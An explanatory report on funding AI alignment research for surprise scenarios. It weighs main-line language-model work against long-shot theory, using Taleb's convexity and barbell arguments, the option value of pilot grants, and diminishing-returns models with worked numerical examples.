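# Funding AI alignment research for unexpected scenarios

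## The question funders face

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, defines AI alignment research in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026) as the search for ways to make and use AI so that it does what people intend, it causes no harmful side effects, and people can still oversee and control it. Most of this research assumes that AI will keep developing roughly as it does now. Funders have to decide how much to spend on work that would be useful mainly if that assumption fails.

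Suppose a donor has $500,000 and two applications. One team wants to build more tests of whether current language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can carry out dangerous tasks or deceive their users. The other wants to work on the mathematics of goal-directed agents in general, which would matter most if a different kind of AI replaces language models. The testing team will very probably have something useful within a year or two. The theorists may never produce anything, and if language models keep improving, perhaps nobody will need their results.

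The technology investor Jaan Tallinn faced a version of this choice in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $548,000 for METR, which evaluates the abilities of advanced models, and $165,000 for technical research at the Agent Foundations Field Network, a theory group. Of METR's sum, $428,000 was a matching pledge, which Tallinn would pay only as other donors gave. Tallinn could fund both groups, but giving more to METR left less for the theorists.

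Tallinn is one of several individual donors in the field. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, employ their own alignment researchers and pay for some outside work. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all contributed to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, which supports independent research and standardised tests of frontier models. Among foundations, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the biggest funder, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), and most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Governments also fund research, often jointly with others. The £27 million for UK AISI's Alignment Project comes from public agencies, labs and foundations.

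Whichever application the donor picks, the results will probably come late. UK AISI opened the Alignment Project in July 2025, received more than 800 applications, and named its first 60 grantees in February 2026. After that, a team has to hire people, the idea has to work, and an AI developer has to adopt it. Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, mentioned a then-new method that used human feedback to teach a program to do a backflip. A closely related method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, became a standard part of chatbots around 2022. Building a supply of researchers can take even longer. In 2019 Coefficient Giving made a $250,000 grant to a side project by some students connected with Stanford. It grew into MATS, a training programme that the foundation's *2025 Letter from the CEO* counts among its most important grantees.

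The delay may shrink as AI takes over more of the research. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* (2026) describes funding for Resolution, a new organisation that hopes to automate part of alignment work. The grant has a base of $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Resolution's plans cover theory as well as experiments, so theoretical work is not always a small, poorly funded part of a portfolio.

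### The main line and two surprises

In this report, the main line is the course of AI development that most researchers and funders plan for, in which today's methods improve step by step. Those methods centre on large language models, neural networks that developers train on vast amounts of text and other data and then refine with further training. A surprise scenario is a course that departs sharply from the main line, whether or not anyone gave it a probability beforehand. Two surprise scenarios matter most for alignment funding.

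A paradigm change happens when developers start building the most capable AI with methods substantially different from those behind today's large language models. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies the brain, describes an example in *Foom and Doom 1* (2025). He expects somebody to work out a learning algorithm like that of the human cortex and build AI that figures things out from scratch, rather than imitating human writing as language models do. He guesses that training such a system to human level would take about one gaming graphics card rather than a data centre.

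What counts as a new paradigm is partly a matter of definition, so two people can expect much the same machines and still give very different odds of a paradigm change. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, compared the history of AI to an evolutionary tree in which neural networks appear in the 1950s, modern deep learning in 2010, and the transformer, the design behind language models, in 2017. On this picture, the useful question is how far back the next kind of AI shares an ancestor with the present kind. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), defines the "current paradigm" broadly enough to include most systems that gain their abilities through large-scale learning and search. Byrnes's brain-like AI might well fit that definition, although it is plainly a paradigm change on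 the narrower definition above.

In an abrupt takeoff, AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it in months or less, which leaves little time for new research. Such a takeoff doesn't require a new paradigm. *AI 2027*, a scenario by a group of forecasters, describes language models taking over more and more of AI research, which speeds up their own improvement until the world changes radically within months. Byrnes expects a similarly fast takeoff from the brain-like method. Once that method does anything impressive, Byrnes thinks, as little as 0 to 30 person-years of further work would separate it from superintelligence, and going from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence would take two years at most.

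A paradigm change could also arrive without any jump. Alexander thinks labs will turn to a new method when language models stall, and that progress will then continue from there at about the old rate. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the computing power.

The distinction matters to a funder because the two surprises damage main-line research in different ways. A paradigm change can make findings obsolete, while an abrupt takeoff can leave them valid but remove the time to build on them. In both cases, much depends on whether the warning comes early enough to complete the necessary research. Byrnes thinks it will not, and concludes that researchers must prepare while the next method still looks obscure or useless. Shah and colleagues plan on the assumption that there will be no large, sudden jumps, and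 expect to see the dangers they are now setting aside early enough to respond.

### Improbable, neglected and risky

Arguments about long shots tend to conflate three properties. A scenario is improbable if it is unlikely to happen, and neglected if few people are preparing for it given what is at stake. A project is risky if it is likely to fail, which can be true even if the scenario it was meant for happens.

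Military planners routinely judge how likely a scenario is separately from how neglected it is. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, gave the examples of a crisis over Taiwan and an attack like that of 11 September 2001. Both need thorough plans even if planners think them unlikely. The study advised planners to concentrate on scenarios that are plausible, consequential and challenging, particularly where little preparation has been done, and warned against being drawn to comfortable futures that merely seem probable.

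People can also neglect a scenario without considering it improbable. Byrnes guesses that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance see language models as being on a smooth path to superintelligence. Byrnes adds that many of them will readily agree, if asked directly, that important changes in method are possible, but will answer every other question as if they expected none. The 95% figure is one dissenter's impression, not a survey result, though the habit Byrnes describes is familiar from other kinds of planning.

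Many projects that serve the main line are still risky. UK AISI is funding Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford to test a new way of training neural networks whose outcome should be easier to predict. It may not work at a useful scale, but if it does, it will improve the kind of AI that exists now. Researchers also disagree about what sort of problem main-line alignment is. In a 2025 talk, *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, UK AISI's chief scientist Geoffrey Irving argued that nobody yet knows whether alignment resembles computer security, with the AI as an adversary, or a search for training conditions that produce good behaviour. A funder could take large risks on that question alone without supporting any research on unexpected scenarios.

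Dependable work can also be useful in a surprise scenario. The fraction of main-line research that stays useful in such a scenario is its transfer. *Could LLM alignment research reduce x-risk*, an essay written for a programme at the research group Redwood, examines which current methods would still work on AI that is not a language model. Black-box evaluations, which look only at what a system does, not how it works inside, should carry over without modification. Methods that read a model's written chain of reasoning would carry over badly, since a different system might not write its reasoning down. According to the essay, even black-box results might mean something else for another kind of AI. A questionnaire that reliably detects flattery in language models could still be run on such a system but might predict nothing about it.

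Agent theory like that in the donor's second application is dedicated work, meaning research chosen because it would matter in a particular surprise scenario. It is usually risky as well. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, a grantmaker explained a $25,000 grant to a group that supports basic research by saying that some of the work was unlikely to succeed but might be critical if AI improved explosively or if plans to have AI help with alignment failed.

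A rough formula keeps the three properties separate. For any one scenario,

value of a project = P × S × D

where P is the probability of the scenario, S is the chance that the project succeeds if the scenario comes about, and D is the good that success would do, given what other people have already done. An improbable scenario means a low P and a risky project means a low S. Neglect usually raises D, because early work on a problem can pick up the easy results.

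Invented numbers can illustrate how the donor's two applications compare. If the tests have P = 0.9, S = 0.8 and D = 1, the product is 0.72. If the theory has P = 0.1 and S = 0.1, it needs a D of 72 to match the tests, meaning that a success in theory would have to do 72 times as much good as a success in testing. If the theorists had an even chance of success, the required D would fall to about 14. How plausible either requirement is depends on how crowded the testing field already is and how badly an unprepared world would fare. A complete estimate would also add up each project's value across every scenario, and the tests would gain a little more value through transfer.

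### Three policies

A funder who concentrates on the main line pays for research that would help if today's methods continue, and treats any benefit in other scenarios as a bonus. The best short argument for doing so is that researchers can't write a usable safety plan for a machine without some idea of how it will work. Shah and colleagues add that approaches with broad theoretical guarantees might be more robust, but it is unclear whether they will be ready in time, while rougher experimental methods can be in place sooner. Concentrating may even help with a paradigm change, if well-aligned language models do much of the work of designing their successors.

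Spreading money by marginal value means giving each further dollar to whatever would do the most good with it, in any scenario. The argument for this policy is that returns diminish, so each further dollar spent on the same problem achieves less than the one before. Even a funder who doesn't favor long shots may find that a fiftieth evaluation project would add less than a second theory project. The Survival and Flourishing Fund works roughly this way. For each application, its evaluators state how the value of additional money changes as the grant grows, Tallinn states how much to defer to each evaluator, and software uses both to simulate how the money would be divided. The estimates vary widely. For the theory network's technical research, one panel's recommendation was $97,000, another's was $43,000 and a third's was nothing.

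A barbell portfolio puts most of the money in dependable work, a small share in many long shots, and little in between. It appeals most when nobody can estimate marginal value because nobody has foreseen some of the possible surprises. With a small grant, a funder can lose no more than the amount of the grant, as long as the research does no harm, while a rare success could be worth many times that. This is a convex payoff, meaning that the possible gains exceed the possible losses. With $500,000, a barbell funder might give $450,000 to the testing team and divide the rest among ten theorists, expecting most of them to fail.

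The barbell is narrower than the older advice to diversify. Krakovna argued in 2017 that a line of research is worth having if it helps cover the range of reasonable assumptions about future AI, and that the field should hedge against unknown unknowns. But one of the neglected assumptions Krakovna listed was that future AI will be moderately similar to today's, and a strict barbell puts almost no money into research on that middle ground. *My research agenda and work*, a more recent statement by an alignment researcher, describes a similar gap: most research assumes either that future AI will be like current AI or that nobody can know what it will be like, and few people try to predict how the first dangerous systems will differ from present ones.

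In a given year the three policies might produce similar lists of grants, but funders following them would respond differently to news. If a large foundation announces a big programme in agent theory, a marginal-value funder should move money out of agent theory, since the next dollar there now does less. A barbell funder would keep the same share in long shots and perhaps look for stranger ones. A funder committed to the main line would have no such grants to adjust.

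### What would count as evidence

No one has directly tested these policies. A test would require several similar funders with equal budgets, each following a different policy, and years of waiting to see whether AI developed in a surprising way. Someone would then have to measure how much harm each funder's grants had prevented. AI will develop only once, and prevented harm is very hard to observe.

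The available evidence is indirect, and most of it bears on only one part of the formula. Forecasts help estimate P, though Sarma and colleagues warn that the field lacks resolved forecasts (predictions whose outcomes are now known) against which to check the forecasters. Historical cases in which an unexpected technology tested existing research help estimate transfer. Studies of science funders that deliberately took more risk provide some evidence about S and the size of the rare successes, and counts of the field's money and people indicate roughly how crowded each problem is. Mathematical models relate these quantities, but their results are only as good as the values put into them. Experienced grantmakers' habits are useful evidence of what well-informed people believe, though these grantmakers may all overlook the same things.

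A low P combined with high transfer would favour concentrating on the main line. If returns there diminish steeply and funders can estimate the odds reasonably well, that would favour spreading money by marginal value. The barbell has stricter conditions. Successes must be rare, very large and hard to pick in advance, and grants must be cheap enough that a funder can afford many. The $250,000 that helped to start MATS looks like a success of this kind, but funders can't estimate the odds from it without knowing how many similar grants led nowhere.

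## The case from convexity and barbells

Much of the case for funding long shots comes from Nassim Nicholas Taleb, an essayist and former options trader. In *Understanding Is a Poor Substitute for Convexity (Antifragility)*, Taleb (2012) argued that trial and error produces new technology when people can keep the good results and throw away the bad ones. For example, a cook who adds a spice to hummus tastes it and keeps the new recipe only if it is better. Taleb argued that neither luck nor scientific foresight explains how this process succeeds. Errors sometimes crash planes, and luck can't produce gains in the long run.

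Let x be the outcome of a trial, which can be positive or negative. Someone who can discard failures receives

payoff = max(x, 0)

which is x when x is positive and nothing otherwise. If x is equally likely to be +10 or −10, the average outcome is 0 but the average payoff is 5. If the possible outcomes are +20 and −20, the average outcome is still 0, and the average payoff rises to 10. This is an example of Jensen's inequality, which Johan Jensen published in 1906. For a convex function f, one whose graph bends upwards, the average of f(x) is at least as large as f of the average x. Taleb calls the gap between the two the convexity bias. It grows with uncertainty, so a person with this kind of payoff should welcome uncertainty.

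The formula leaves out the cost of the trial. If a trial costs 6, the narrower gamble loses 1 on average and the wider one gains 4. Taleb calls research a "free option" because its gains have no known upper limit, but a funder still has to pay salaries and use scarce researchers' time.

Taleb also simulated two people, one who knew where to go but had a payoff without convexity, and one who knew nothing but could keep the successes. The ignorant one did much better. The simulation illustrates the theorem but is not evidence about real research, since the result depends on how much knowledge and randomness the programmer puts in.

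### Many small trials

Taleb turned the argument into rules for research. One is to keep each trial cheap and divide the budget equally among as many trials as possible, a "1/N" strategy, because nobody knows the winner in advance and one trial in a thousand can account for half of all the gains. If alignment grants followed the same pattern, ten grants would have about a 1% chance of including such a winner, the first 60 grants from UK AISI's Alignment Project about 6%, and a thousand grants about 63%. Most donors are too small to follow this rule alone, but their grants could form part of a large enough portfolio across the field.

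Dividing the money raises the average number of successes only when small grants have a better chance of success per dollar than large ones. If a $50,000 grant has exactly a tenth of the chance of success of a $500,000 grant, ten small grants will produce as many successes on average as one large one. A better chance per dollar seems plausible for a mathematician who mainly needs time to think, and less plausible for a team that needs a lot of computing power. Taleb called the strategy "optimal" in his draft of the essay, but in the published version he called it "almost always best" when payoffs are convex.

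Another rule is to keep commitments short. According to Taleb, five one-year options in a row are worth far more than a single five-year option. Suppose each year's work is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10. A funder who can keep or discard each year separately gains 25 on average over five years. A funder who must accept or reject all five years together gains about 9.4, because the bad years cancel some of the good ones. This assumes each year's results are useful on their own. Five years of work on one hard theorem may produce nothing to judge in the first four, in which case annual reviews add little except the risk of stopping too early.

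Short commitments can also deter people. In *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation*, a review of venture capital research, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2015) noted that many founders avoid investors who are quick to shut companies down. But investors who promise to be patient become less willing to fund the most novel projects, because they have given up much of the benefit of stopping.

Taleb also wants funders to pay for negative results. If exactly one of 20 approaches works and nobody records the failures, researchers who pick at random will need 20 attempts on average to find it. If they record every failure and never repeat one, they will need 10.5. In practice a failed grant may only show that one team couldn't make an approach work, so the saving would be smaller.

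One of Taleb's rules, that theory grows out of practice more often than the reverse (physics is an exception), makes his argument harder to use in support of agent theory. The essay's best example of convex research is from the 1920s, when Gerhard Domagk and others tried hundreds of dyes as drugs with little understanding of the biology. Domagk could find out whether a dye worked. Theorists can check a proof about goal-directed agents, but they can't yet check whether it describes the AI that will replace language models, so it is much harder for them to know which results to keep.

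Critics have told Taleb that this amounts to buying lottery tickets, which usually cost more than they are worth. Taleb replies that lotteries are artificial games with a known top prize, while the gains from research have no known ceiling. Even so, a particular research project may cost more than it is worth. The gains from alignment research are also limited in a sense, since research on one scenario can at most remove the danger in that scenario.

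### The barbell in finance and in research

Bond traders use the word "barbell" for a portfolio of short-term and long-term bonds with nothing in between. *Tail Risk Constraints and Maximum Entropy* (Geman, Geman and Taleb, 2014) defines it more broadly as putting a fraction w of the money into the most conservative assets and the remaining 1 − w into very risky ones. An investor with 80% in cash knows without a forecast that they can't lose more than 20%.

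The usual portfolio theory, which goes back to the economist Harry Markowitz, requires forecasts. An investor looks for the portfolio with the lowest variance at a given average return, and so must estimate each asset's average return and how the assets move together. The theory also treats unexpected gains as no better than unexpected losses. Geman and colleagues begin with limits like those that banks set on their traders, which cap the probability of a loss beyond a certain level and the average size of such losses. For everything else they assume as little as possible, by choosing the probability distribution with the greatest entropy, roughly the most spread-out one that respects the limits. The resulting distribution has tightly limited losses and very uncertain gains, like a barbell.

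This derivation is meant for investors who must avoid large losses and know little else about their prospects. It does not show that a barbell earns more than other portfolios. In its simplest version, the average return is one of the inputs.

A barbell investor avoids medium-risk assets because they can lose far more than anyone expected. A grant that does no harm can lose only the money spent on it, so grantmakers have much less reason to avoid medium-risk research projects. If such a project does more good per dollar than very safe or very risky ones, the argument from finance gives no reason to skip it.

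The safe end of the barbell is also less safe in research than in finance. Cash keeps its value when the risky assets fail, but main-line research can lose most of its value in a surprise scenario. If only 20% of that value transfers, a funder who put 90% of the budget into main-line work would have the equivalent of 18% of the budget left from it. A better safe end would be unspent money or dependable work with high transfer, such as black-box evaluations.

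*My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence* gives examples of what a funder could support at the risky end of the barbell. It describes an interest in technical work ambitious enough that it might apply even to strongly superintelligent systems, such as the work of the theorist John Wentworth and the research group Orthogonal. It also covers efforts to have automated research systems develop such theory. A grantmaker with this strategy makes no safe grants, but the field as a whole could still be a barbell if larger funders pay for the dependable work.

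### What the right to stop is worth

The best argument for small, risky grants depends on the funder being able to stop. Suppose a research programme costs 20 and has a 5% chance of yielding 300, in whatever units the funder uses to measure good. Funding it outright loses 5 on average, since 5% of 300 is 15. But suppose a pilot costing 1 would reveal whether the programme works. The funder pays for the pilot and funds the full programme only if the pilot shows that it works, which happens 5% of the time. The average gain is then 0.05 × (300 − 20) − 1 = 13. The improvement comes from not spending 20 on a programme that would fail, since the pilot doesn't make the programme any more likely to work.

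| What happens | Average gain |
|---|---|
| The funder pays for the full programme at once | 0.05 × 300 − 20 = −5 |
| The funder pays for a pilot and expands it if it works | 0.05 × 280 − 1 = 13 |
| The pilot works or fails, but there is no time to expand it | −1 |
| The funder can expand the pilot, but it has a 5% chance of doing harm worth 300 | 13 − 15 = −2 |

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf give a similar example in which the experiment leaves some doubt. A start-up needs $11 million and has a 1% chance of being worth $1 billion, so an investor who pays for everything at once loses $1 million on average. An experiment has a 10% chance of good news, which would raise the chance of success to 10%, and otherwise shows that the start-up will fail. The investor should be willing to pay up to $8.9 million for that experiment, even though the start-up would still have a 90% chance of failing after good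 news.

In *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, Roberts and Weitzman (1981) worked out a general rule for projects with many stages. In their model a funder can stop at any stage, so the value at the end is max(μ, 0), where μ is the benefit the project turns out to offer. The more uncertain the benefit, the lower its expected value can be while the project is still worth starting. In *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, Weitzman, Newey and Rabin applied the rule to a proposal that the US government subsidise liquid fuel made from coal. They thought the government should consider whether the fuel looked good enough to justify one more step, rather than debate a crash programme. On their main estimates from 1980, it was worth continuing as long as the fuel was expected to cost no more than $11 a barrel above imported oil.

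In the same model, the advantage disappears if the funder learns nothing along the way or can't reverse the decision. Then only the average benefit matters, and extra variance adds no value.

A funder also needs time to expand a pilot that succeeds. If q is the probability of having enough time, the pilot in the example has an expected gain of 14q − 1, so it breaks even when q is about 7%. A pilot can therefore be worthwhile even if there will probably be too little time. An abrupt takeoff is still a serious problem because it could push q close to zero. The funder could expand before the takeoff, but only if the pilot has produced clear results by then. For research on a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet, clear results may not be available until that AI exists.

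Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf discuss "financing risk", the danger that a healthy start-up can't raise its next round because investors have left the sector. Investors can protect a company by giving it more money at the start, but then they save less if they later stop funding it. Similarly, an alignment funder who spends a whole budget on pilots is relying on somebody else to fund the ones that succeed.

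Pilots will rarely give a perfect answer, but they can still be worth funding. Let d be the chance that a pilot looks good when the full programme would work, and f the chance that it looks good when the programme would fail. A funder who expands every pilot that looks good gains 14d − 19f − 1 on average. If d is 80% and f is 10%, the gain is 8.3. With d at 80%, the pilot is still worth funding until f reaches about 54%. Funders might be able to keep f below that level, even if they are poor at choosing between proposals on paper. At one successful venture capital firm, according to Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, the correlation between the partners' first scores and the eventual results was only 0.1.

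Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue that investors drift towards industries where experiments are cheap and informative, regardless of where society most needs new ideas. Alignment researchers can run such experiments on today's language models. A funder who looked only for valuable options might therefore end up with many small, risky projects on these models and few that would help after a paradigm change.

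### When a small grant can do large harm

The example becomes a loss if the pilot also has a 5% chance of doing harm worth 300. The break-even chance of harm is about 4.3%, slightly below the chance of success. Stopping after the pilot doesn't help, because the harm would already have happened. In *Trial With Small Error* (2013), a clip from a lecture, Taleb complained that "trial and error" is a misleading name, since the method works only when the errors are small.

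In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) accept tinkering where harm stays local and people can recover from it. But if an action might cause irreversible harm to the whole world, they want its supporters to show with near-certainty that it is safe. A one-in-ten-thousand risk of ruin becomes a 63% risk after ten thousand independent repetitions, so the advice to run as many trials as possible is dangerous if each trial carries even a tiny risk of ruin.

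Most alignment research would pass this test, since a mistaken theorem or a disappointing experiment does little damage outside the project. The principle is harder to apply to research that might speed up the development of dangerous AI. It works best when doing nothing is safe, and people who fund alignment research generally believe that doing nothing is dangerous too. They have to compare one risk of catastrophe with another, and the principle is little help with that.

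Kokotajlo and Oprea (2020) make the philosophical case in *Counterproductive Altruism* that harm can be as extreme as success. Many donors believe that the best charitable projects do orders of magnitude more good than average ones, so they accept many failures for a few large successes. Kokotajlo and Oprea argue that the usual evidence for this belief also suggests that the worst projects do orders of magnitude more harm than ordinary failures. A class of projects could then be harmful overall even if almost every project in it did good. For instance, 99 grants that each did 3 units of good would not make up for one that did 300 units of harm.

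They also describe how a well-meant project can do harm by deterring a better one. If a mediocre team takes on an important problem, a better team may think its help isn't needed and work on something else. If the better team would have succeeded, the full value of that success is lost. This seems less of a worry for neglected research than for a crowded field, because neglected research often has no better team waiting to do it.

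In an online discussion of *Counterproductive Altruism*, one commenter said that the top two or three AI labs all grew out of the AI safety movement. Another replied that without those labs, the same people might be working at Google or Meta, with much less of a safety culture. The exchange doesn't settle whether the movement has done more good than harm, but when its largest effects are disputed, it is hard to assume that the worst a grant can do is waste money.

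### Whether extinction already limits the losses

Some people who think that AI will probably cause human extinction answer that, if most current safety work is useless, funders should move some money to strange projects, which have a better chance of an exceptional result. For example, a successful attempt to raise human intelligence might change a great deal, while another successful evaluation project would change little. They admit that strange projects can also go badly wrong, but the bad outcome is extinction, which they think ordinary projects are leading to anyway. They argue that even ruining the field's reputation would do little harm if the field would also fail with a good one.

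A high-variance project can be the better one to fund when only a large success would be enough. Suppose humanity survives if its preparation reaches 100, and it is on track to reach 80. A conventional project that is certain to add 10 would still leave it short. A strange project with a one-in-three chance of adding 30 has the same average but gives humanity a one-in-three chance of surviving. If preparation were on track to reach 95, though, the conventional project would guarantee survival and the strange one would leave a two-in-three chance of extinction.

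The value of the strange projects therefore depends on what a funder means by a 95% chance of extinction. One funder might mean that the future is chaotic and things go well only if something unlikely happens. Another might be 95% sure that alignment is extremely hard, and expect things to go well if it turns out to be easy or if takeoff is slow enough for governments to react. For the second funder, the strange projects may be useless if alignment is hard, and may cause trouble in the only worlds that would otherwise have been fine.

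A simple inequality shows how much this objection weakens the argument. Let D be the probability that the world is heading for extinction, r the chance that a project rescues such a world, and h the chance that it wrecks a world that would otherwise have survived. The project raises the chance of survival if

D × r > (1 − D) × h.

When D is 95%, the project is worthwhile even if it is only a nineteenth as likely to rescue a doomed world as to wreck a good one, but when D is 20%, a rescue must be four times as likely as a wreck. Committed pessimists can therefore accept the objection and still favour some strange projects, as long as r is not close to zero. Funders who think extinction is unlikely have much more reason to worry about harm.

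Unusual projects could damage a world that was doing well. A reckless public stunt might make AI safety look ridiculous when a government was close to regulating AI. A funder known for backing ideas that almost nobody expects to work could attract people who mainly want the money, and make the field worse for serious researchers. Some people in the field also worry that an AI with almost the right values could create something worse than extinction, so that failed work on teaching values might do more harm than no work.

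Another objection is that scattered effort weakens pressure for change. Companies and politicians can more easily ignore campaigners who make ten different demands, so concentrated lobbying may achieve more. Technical projects can also weaken pressure if they let a lab point to its safety researchers while carrying on as before. These are good reasons not to apply the 1/N rule to political campaigns, many of which achieve nothing until they are large enough to win. These reasons matter less for funding a few theorists working on agents, who take little away from any campaign.

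The threshold argument is also easy to stretch too far, because many of the benefits of research add up. One project might be certain to reduce the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, while another has an even chance of reducing it by 2 points or not at all. If the reductions add, ten projects of either kind lower the risk by 10 points on average, so the second kind's greater variance is no advantage. Variance wasn't itself an advantage in the earlier threshold example either. The strange project was better because it raised the chance of survival by a third, while the conventional project didn't raise it at all. Once a funder has estimated how much each project changes the chance of survival, variance is no further reason to favor a project, and any reason to divide the money must come from another consideration, such as diminishing returns.

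## Diminishing returns as the reason to spread money

Ozy and Scott (2014) debated whether donors should support several charities or only one in *Ozy vs. Scott on Charity Baskets*. Scott thought people confuse two reasons for dividing their money. One is disaster aversion, the fear of putting everything into a project that fails, and the other is low-hanging fruit, or diminishing returns. Portfolio theory in finance starts from the fear of loss, but diminishing returns are the better reason for a donor to alignment research to spread money.

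### What portfolio theory assumes

Markowitz (1952), in *Portfolio Selection*, began with a puzzle. An investor who wants only the highest expected return should buy nothing but the security that offers it, yet sensible investors hold many. Markowitz's answer was that investors also dislike variance, the average squared distance between the actual return and the expected one. If X<sub>i</sub> is the share of the money in security i, μ<sub>i</sub> is its expected return, and σ<sub>ij</sub> is the covariance of securities i and j (a measure of how far they rise and fall together), then

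expected return = Σ X<sub>i</sub> μ<sub>i</sub>

variance = Σ Σ X<sub>i</sub> X<sub>j</sub> σ<sub>ij</sub>

Investors choose among the portfolios with the lowest variance for their return, according to how much risk they will accept.

Most of the benefit of diversifying comes from low covariance. Suppose two securities have the same expected return and a variance of 100 each. A portfolio split equally between them has a variance of 50 if their returns are uncorrelated, but still 100 if they are perfectly correlated. For the same reason, Markowitz thought that a portfolio of sixty railway shares would be less diversified than one of sixty shares from different industries.

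Investors have good reason to dislike variance in their own wealth, since losing half of one's savings usually hurts more than gaining the same amount helps. A donor who wants to make a catastrophe less likely has a roughly linear goal, in which cutting the risk by 2 percentage points is worth twice as much as cutting it by 1. Such a donor has no reason to accept a lower expected benefit in exchange for less variance, and so seems to be left with the rule Markowitz rejected, of putting everything into the best option.

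But that rule assumes that a security's expected return stays the same however much of it the investor holds, an assumption Markowitz makes in a footnote. This is close to true for someone buying a few railway shares, but false for a large funder, who soon runs out of the best applicants. Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, notes that a donor who maximises expected good should divide a gift only if returns diminish or if one charity's work changes how much another can do.

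### Equalising marginal values

Let p<sub>i</sub> be the probability of scenario i, x<sub>i</sub> the total that everyone spends on preparing for it, and R(x) the good that this preparation does if the scenario happens. The funder tries to maximise

p<sub>1</sub> R(x<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub> R(x<sub>2</sub>) + …

With diminishing returns, R is concave, so it rises more slowly as x grows. The marginal value of spending on scenario i is p<sub>i</sub> times the slope of R at x<sub>i</sub>. If one scenario has a higher marginal value than another, the funder can do more good by moving money towards it. The best division therefore has equal marginal values across all the scenarios the funder supports. If success would matter twice as much in one scenario, its marginal value doubles. Because x<sub>i</sub> includes other people's spending, a neglected scenario starts where R is steep.

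The answer depends on how quickly returns diminish. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, considered a single problem whose difficulty nobody knows even to within a factor of ten. Suppose it will take somewhere between x and y units of work, and every doubling in that range is equally likely to contain the answer. The chance of having solved it after z units is then

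ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

If the range is 1 to 10,000 units, each doubling of effort adds about 7.5 percentage points. Ten more units would add about 7.5 points for a problem that has received 10 units, but only about 1.1 points for one that has received 90.

Cotton-Barratt argued that a whole research field can follow the same logarithmic pattern if its problems range widely in difficulty and the hard ones are no more valuable than the easy ones. When researchers solve the easiest problems first, each new batch is about as useful as the last but costs several times as much. The pattern is less reliable at the beginning or end of a field, or if one discovery is worth far more than the rest. Research for surprise scenarios may well be at the beginning, where a logarithmic curve can't be right because it would give the first unit of funding an infinite marginal value. Some problems also have a minimum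 cost, so a small gift to one of them may achieve nothing.

### An example with two scenarios

Suppose the main line has a probability of 0.8 and the field has already spent 90 units on it, while a surprise scenario has a probability of 0.2 and has received 10 units. These numbers are only an illustration. If returns are logarithmic, R(x) = ln x and its slope is 1/x, so the next unit is worth

0.8 / 90 ≈ 0.0089 on the main line

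0.2 / 10 = 0.02 on the surprise

The next unit does 2.25 times as much good on the surprise, although the surprise is four times less likely.

With logarithmic returns and no transfer, the field's money is best divided in proportion to the probabilities. A funder with 20 units would bring the total to 120, of which 96 should go to the main line and 24 to the surprise. The funder should therefore give 6 units to the main line and 14 to dedicated work on the surprise. The first 12.5 units should all go to dedicated work, which has the higher marginal value until that point. After that, the funder should give four units to the main line for every one to dedicated work.

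A donor with half a unit should thus put all of it into dedicated work. Snowden (2019) likewise concludes in *Should we give to more than one charity?* that the best reasons for dividing donations apply mainly to large grantmaking institutions. But small donors can together give too much to dedicated work if they all reason this way. If twenty donors with one unit each see the same gap and give at the same time, they will bring dedicated work to 30 units, 6 more than is best. *Philanthropic diversification*, an encyclopedia-style article, gives this as a reason for donors to coordinate.

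### When main-line research transfers

The example so far assumes that main-line research is useless in the surprise scenario. Now suppose that a fraction t of it remains useful, and that this part is as good as dedicated work. The field then has 10 + 90t units of preparation for the surprise. A unit of dedicated work is worth

0.2 / (10 + 90t)

and a unit of main-line work is worth

0.8 / 90 + 0.2t / (10 + 90t)

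The next unit of funding does equal good on the main line and on dedicated work when t, the share of main-line work that transfers to the surprise, is one ninth, or about 11%. At that point, the main line has supplied as much useful preparation for the surprise as all the dedicated work. If t is higher, the next unit does more good on the main line.

If black-box evaluations made up just a ninth of main-line spending and transferred completely, dedicated work would have no advantage, even if every other main-line project became worthless. With logarithmic returns, a field starting from nothing should do no dedicated work if transfer is at least as high as the probability of the surprise, which is 20% here.

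Dedicated work can also transfer to the main line. A theory of goal-directed agents might make language models safer even if no surprise ever came. If a fifth of dedicated work were useful on the main line, main-line work would need a transfer of about 16%, rather than 11%, to match dedicated work. The calculation also treats transferred work as a perfect substitute for dedicated work. If main-line tests could detect bad behaviour in a new kind of AI but not explain it, more tests would do little to reduce the need for theory.

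### How fragile the answer is

Small changes to the other assumptions can reverse the result too. In one family of curves, the marginal value of spending is proportional to x<sup>−η</sup>, where x is the amount spent and η (eta) measures how quickly returns diminish. Logarithmic returns have an η of 1. *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility* mentions that Coefficient Giving used an η of 0.375 for money given through GiveWell, a charity evaluator. With that value, doubling the spending lowers the marginal value by only 23%, compared with 50% on a logarithmic curve.

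| Probability of surprise | η | Transfer | Value of next dedicated unit ÷ next main-line unit | Dedicated work's part of a 20-unit grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 0 | 2.25 | 14 |
| 5% | 1 | 0 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 10% | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 30% | 1 | 0 | 3.86 | 20 |
| 20% | 0.375 | 0 | 0.57 | 0 |
| 20% | 2 | 0 | 20.25 | 20 |
| 20% | 1 | 5% | 1.44 | 9 |
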